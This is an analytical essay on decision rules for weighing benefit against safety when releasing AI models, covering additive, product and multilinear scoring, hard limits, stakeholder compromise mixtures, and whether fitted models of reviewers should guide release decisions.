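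The placebo does worse under the product and the Scale Loss Score because its response score is low. The response scale runs from 20% to 80%, so a 37% response rate scores 0.28. If the scale started at 0% and the analyst adjusted the equal weights for the wider range, the placebo's lead in the product score at the observed rates would grow from under 4% to over 6%.

These percentages depend only on which treatment scores higher in each draw, so they can't distinguish multiplying the scores from adding their logarithms. The gap between 7.2% and 37.0% comes from penalising low scores more steeply and is not evidence of an interaction between benefit and risk.

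Menzies and colleagues also simulated trials of two drugs, each with one benefit and one risk, for 729 combinations of true rates. When one drug was clearly better on both benefit and risk, all four rules gave similar recommendations. They disagreed more when one drug had extreme rates. In one case, the first drug helped 50% of patients and harmed 50%, while the second helped 90% and harmed 70%. The second, more extreme drug was recommended in 92% of simulated trials under the weighted sum, 84% under the multilinear rule, 32% under the product and 13% under the Scale Loss Score.

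Steep penalties are a disadvantage when both options are dangerous. If two drugs each harm 90% of patients, but one helps 90% and the other 80%, the first is better. It was recommended in 75% of trials under the weighted sum but only 27% under the product, because chance differences in the very low safety scores outweighed the difference in benefit. A developer could face the same problem if both releasing a model and holding it back were very hazardous.

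The simulation also included cases where benefit and risk were correlated within each drug's trial data. Positive correlation changed the probability of a recommendation by at least 5 percentage points in 13.9% of the combinations under the weighted sum, 12.5% under the multilinear rule, 6.0% under the product and 3.4% under the Scale Loss Score. These percentages come from the preprint, *A Comparison of Various Aggregation Functions in Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis* (2021), because the published version swaps the figures for the product and the multilinear rule.

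Menzies and colleagues recommend the product and the Scale Loss Score. They judged the rules by Saint-Hilary and colleagues' two principles, which both of these rules satisfy by construction. Two of the three researchers had also helped develop the Scale Loss Score. They didn't test which rule best predicts regulators' own judgements. They object to the multilinear rule partly because it is complex, with four criteria requiring 11 interaction terms, but this is much less of a problem for a release decision with two scores and one interaction.

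### The invented case with uncertain inputs

The invented case has three options: general release (*b* = 1.00, *s* = 0.35), limited release (0.55 and 0.75) and holding (0 and 1). Under the additive rule with weight *w* on benefit, their values are

general release: 0.35 + 0.65w

limited release: 0.75 − 0.20w

holding: 1 − w

As before, general release is best if *w* is above 0.47, limited release if it is between 0.31 and 0.47, and holding if it is below 0.31. Two evaluators who both add benefits and hazards can therefore reach opposite decisions if their values of *w* differ enough.

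The analyst should next work out how far a safety score would have to move, with everything else fixed, to change the best option.

| Rule | Best option | Safety scores that would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Additive, *w* = 0.5 | General release | General release below 0.30, or limited release above 0.80 |
| Additive, *w* = 0.2 | Hold | Limited release above 0.86, or general release above 0.75 |
| Simple product | Limited release | General release above 0.41, or limited release below 0.64 |
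| Multilinear, k_b = 0.10, k_s = 0.40 | Limited release | General release above 0.51, or limited release below 0.53 |

A drop of just over 0.05 in the safety score for general release is enough to change the equal-weight additive result, while the multilinear result is much more secure.

An analyst who can estimate the likely errors can convert these margins into probabilities. Suppose the errors in the safety scores for general and limited release are roughly normal and independent, each with a standard deviation of 0.10. The probability that general release is better than limited release is then 64% under the equal-weight additive rule and 10% under the multilinear rule.

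But the errors probably aren't independent, because both options use the same model. If reviewers underestimate its skill at hacking, they will probably rate both options as safer than they are. With a correlation of 0.8 between the errors, the probabilities become 79% and less than 1%. Assuming independence would therefore overstate the uncertainty in the choice.

The weights are uncertain too. Suppose a study estimates an additive evaluator's weight on benefit at 0.45, with a standard error of 0.10. If the analyst treats this as a normal distribution for the true weight, the probability of being the best option is 50% for limited release, 42% for general release and 8% for holding. These probabilities don't account for how much value a wrong choice would lose. If the true weight is 0.25, general release loses 0.24 of value compared with the best option, and limited release loses 0.05. If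 the true weight is 0.65, limited release loses 0.15. Limited release is therefore the less risky choice over this range.

The analyst may also be unsure which rule the evaluator follows. The additive and multilinear rules both give 0 to the worst combination and 1 to the best, so the analyst can average an option's values under the two rules, weighting each by the rule's probability. General release scores 0.025 higher than limited release under the equal-weight additive rule and 0.146 lower under the multilinear rule. General release therefore has the higher average only if the additive rule's probability exceeds about 85%. If that probability is 70%, limited release has the higher average, but an analyst who used only the more probable rule would choose general release.

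### Keeping a hard limit outside the score

An analyst can't sensibly include a hard limit in an average over the rules an evaluator might hold. If a forbidden release has a value of minus infinity, even a 1% chance that the evaluator holds the limit rules out the release. If the release has a value of 0, a large enough benefit under the other rules can outweigh the limit. The analyst should apply the limit first and calculate values only for the options it allows.

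A limit belongs outside the score if law or company policy imposes it, or if evaluators kept refusing a hazardous release no matter how much its benefits grew. A steeply curved penalty is a poor substitute. With equal weights, the Scale Loss Score gives general release a loss of 2.69 and limited release a loss of 2.50. The gap is small because the penalty becomes infinite only at *s* = 0, so the score wouldn't represent an evaluator who refuses every release with *s* below 0.6.

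The developer must also decide how confident it needs to be that a release option meets the limit. Suppose the limit is *s* = 0.6 and the estimate for limited release is 0.75, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The probability that limited release meets the limit is about 93%, so this option passes if the required confidence is 90% and fails if it is 95%. The developer should choose the confidence level before seeing the scores. If reviewers have already lowered the safety score to be cautious, requiring high confidence as well would count the same uncertainty twice.

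### When evaluators follow different rules

Averaging over rules makes sense when the analyst is unsure about one person's rule. It doesn't settle a disagreement between people, because one evaluator's 0.6 may not mean the same as another's.

Suppose a panel has one evaluator for each rule in the last table and a fifth with a hard limit at *s* = 0.9. One wants general release, two want limited release and two want to hold. In a vote between limited release and holding, limited release wins three to two. A company could decide by such a vote, but the fifth evaluator would still consider the result unacceptable.

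Before a vote, the analyst should find out what the evaluators disagree about, for example by applying each person's rule to the same set of scores. If the recommendations then agree, the evaluators disagree about how beneficial or hazardous the options are, and more testing may help. If the recommendations still differ, the evaluators have different priorities. More testing is unlikely to resolve that dispute, so someone with the authority has to choose between those priorities.

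Another approach is to look for an option that everyone can accept, even if it is nobody's favourite. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Paul Goldberg and Teh, 2026) studies this problem for AI deployments. Options can be mixed, for example by sending 90% of traffic to a capable but riskier model and 10% to a safer one. Each stakeholder has a minimum standard and answers only whether a proposed mixture meets it.

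In their example, each of three options is unacceptable to at least one of three stakeholders, but a mixture of 25% of the first, 60% of the second and 15% of the third satisfies everyone.

| Stakeholder | Value of option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Minimum standard | Value of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.725 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.32 |

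In the basic version of the method, the analyst proposes a mixture and asks the stakeholders in turn whether they accept it. When somebody refuses, the analyst asks that person about other mixtures to find exactly where refusal turns into acceptance. The next proposal must satisfy every standard the analyst has learned so far. The process ends when the analyst finds a mixture that everyone accepts or proves that none exists. The analyst often doesn't need to learn everyone's standard in full, which would save time with busy executives. However, the proofs assume that people answer without error, and real evaluators sometimes reverse their choices.

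A proof that no mixture meets everyone's requirements can be useful. Suppose that, in the invented case, an executive requires an average benefit of at least 0.5 and a regulator requires an average safety of at least 0.8. The safest mixture that satisfies the executive is 91% limited release and 9% holding, and its average safety is only 0.77. The executive and the regulator can then stop looking for a compromise among the existing options and ask the engineers for better safeguards. Raising the safety of limited release from 0.75 to 0.80 would satisfy both.

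Mixtures are seriously weak against deliberate misuse, because an attacker can keep trying. If only 10% of requests reach the riskier model, somebody who sends 22 requests has a 90% chance of reaching it at least once. Averaging the two models' safety scores in proportion to traffic would badly underestimate that hazard. The method also assumes that stakeholders judge a mixture by its average value. It can still represent an evaluator who refuses any mixture that includes a forbidden release, if that evaluator values every permitted option at 1 and every forbidden one at 0, and requires an average of at least 1.

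### Should a model of past judgements guide new ones?

A developer with an estimated rule could go further and use the formula to recommend or even make the decision. Some evidence from other fields supports this. Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinicians who used personality-test profiles to tell neurosis from psychosis. On average, their judgements correlated 0.28 with the actual diagnoses. Linear models fitted to each clinician's judgements, without any information about the diagnoses, averaged 0.31, and a model that gave the predictors equal weights reached 0.34. Dawes reported these figures in his 1979 article on improper linear models.

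The models probably did better because a formula gives the same answer each time, while a clinician may judge the same profile differently when tired or distracted. Equal weights also worked well, which suggests that the models' accuracy didn't depend on the clinicians' particular weights.

Release evaluators may be inconsistent too. In the earlier example of a choice experiment, limited release was the best option under the multilinear evaluator's own rule, so applying that rule as a formula would give limited release every time, but the evaluator chose it only 48% of the time.

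But Goldberg could check the clinicians and the models against diagnoses, and release decisions have no comparable right answer. A year without an attack doesn't show that releasing the model was right, because the developer may have been lucky. So it isn't clear what it would mean for a model of a safety reviewer to outperform the reviewer on the whole decision. The comparison is clearer for the forecasts that go into the scores, such as the number of attacks or users. A developer could model a reviewer's forecasts, compare the model's forecasts and the reviewer's with what happens, and use whichever are more accurate.

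Reviewers also sometimes depart from a rule for good reasons. A reviewer may refuse a release after learning that thieves recently stole a similar model, even though the dossier doesn't mention the theft. The analyst would treat that refusal as random error, and applying the formula would still lead to release.

A formula can also fail when new models are more hazardous than the ones in the study. Suppose the study includes only releases with *s* between 0.5 and 1, and the analyst fits an additive formula to the multilinear evaluator's ratings. Within that range, the formula's error is at most about 6 points out of 100. For a release with the greatest benefit and the lowest safety, however, it predicts a rating of 29 when the evaluator would give 10. It also ranks this release above one with no benefit and *s* = 0.5, while the evaluator would rank it below. Frontier developers are especially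 likely to have this problem because each new model may have capabilities that no earlier dossier described.

The moral objection is that reviewers' habits don't justify a rule based on them. If reviewers have learned to give too little weight to harm to people outside the company, a formula fitted to their judgements will repeat the mistake at every release, and may make it look more objective. Removing inconsistency doesn't correct the mistake, and could make the results worse if occasional inconsistent refusals were all that protected outsiders.

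It therefore seems better to use the estimated rule to check reviewers' decisions than to replace the reviewers. Reviewers would write down their decision and reasons before seeing the rule's recommendation, so that it couldn't influence them. If the two differed, the reviewers would have to explain why. They may have made a mistake, know something the scores leave out, or no longer think the rule is defensible. Publishing the rule would also let the people who bear the risk object to it.

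The developer should keep a record of these disagreements. If overrides were equally likely in both directions, the chance that at least nine out of ten would favour release would be about 1%. A company that finds this pattern should suspect that commercial pressure is affecting its decisions, or that the formula is stricter than the rule its reviewers now follow.
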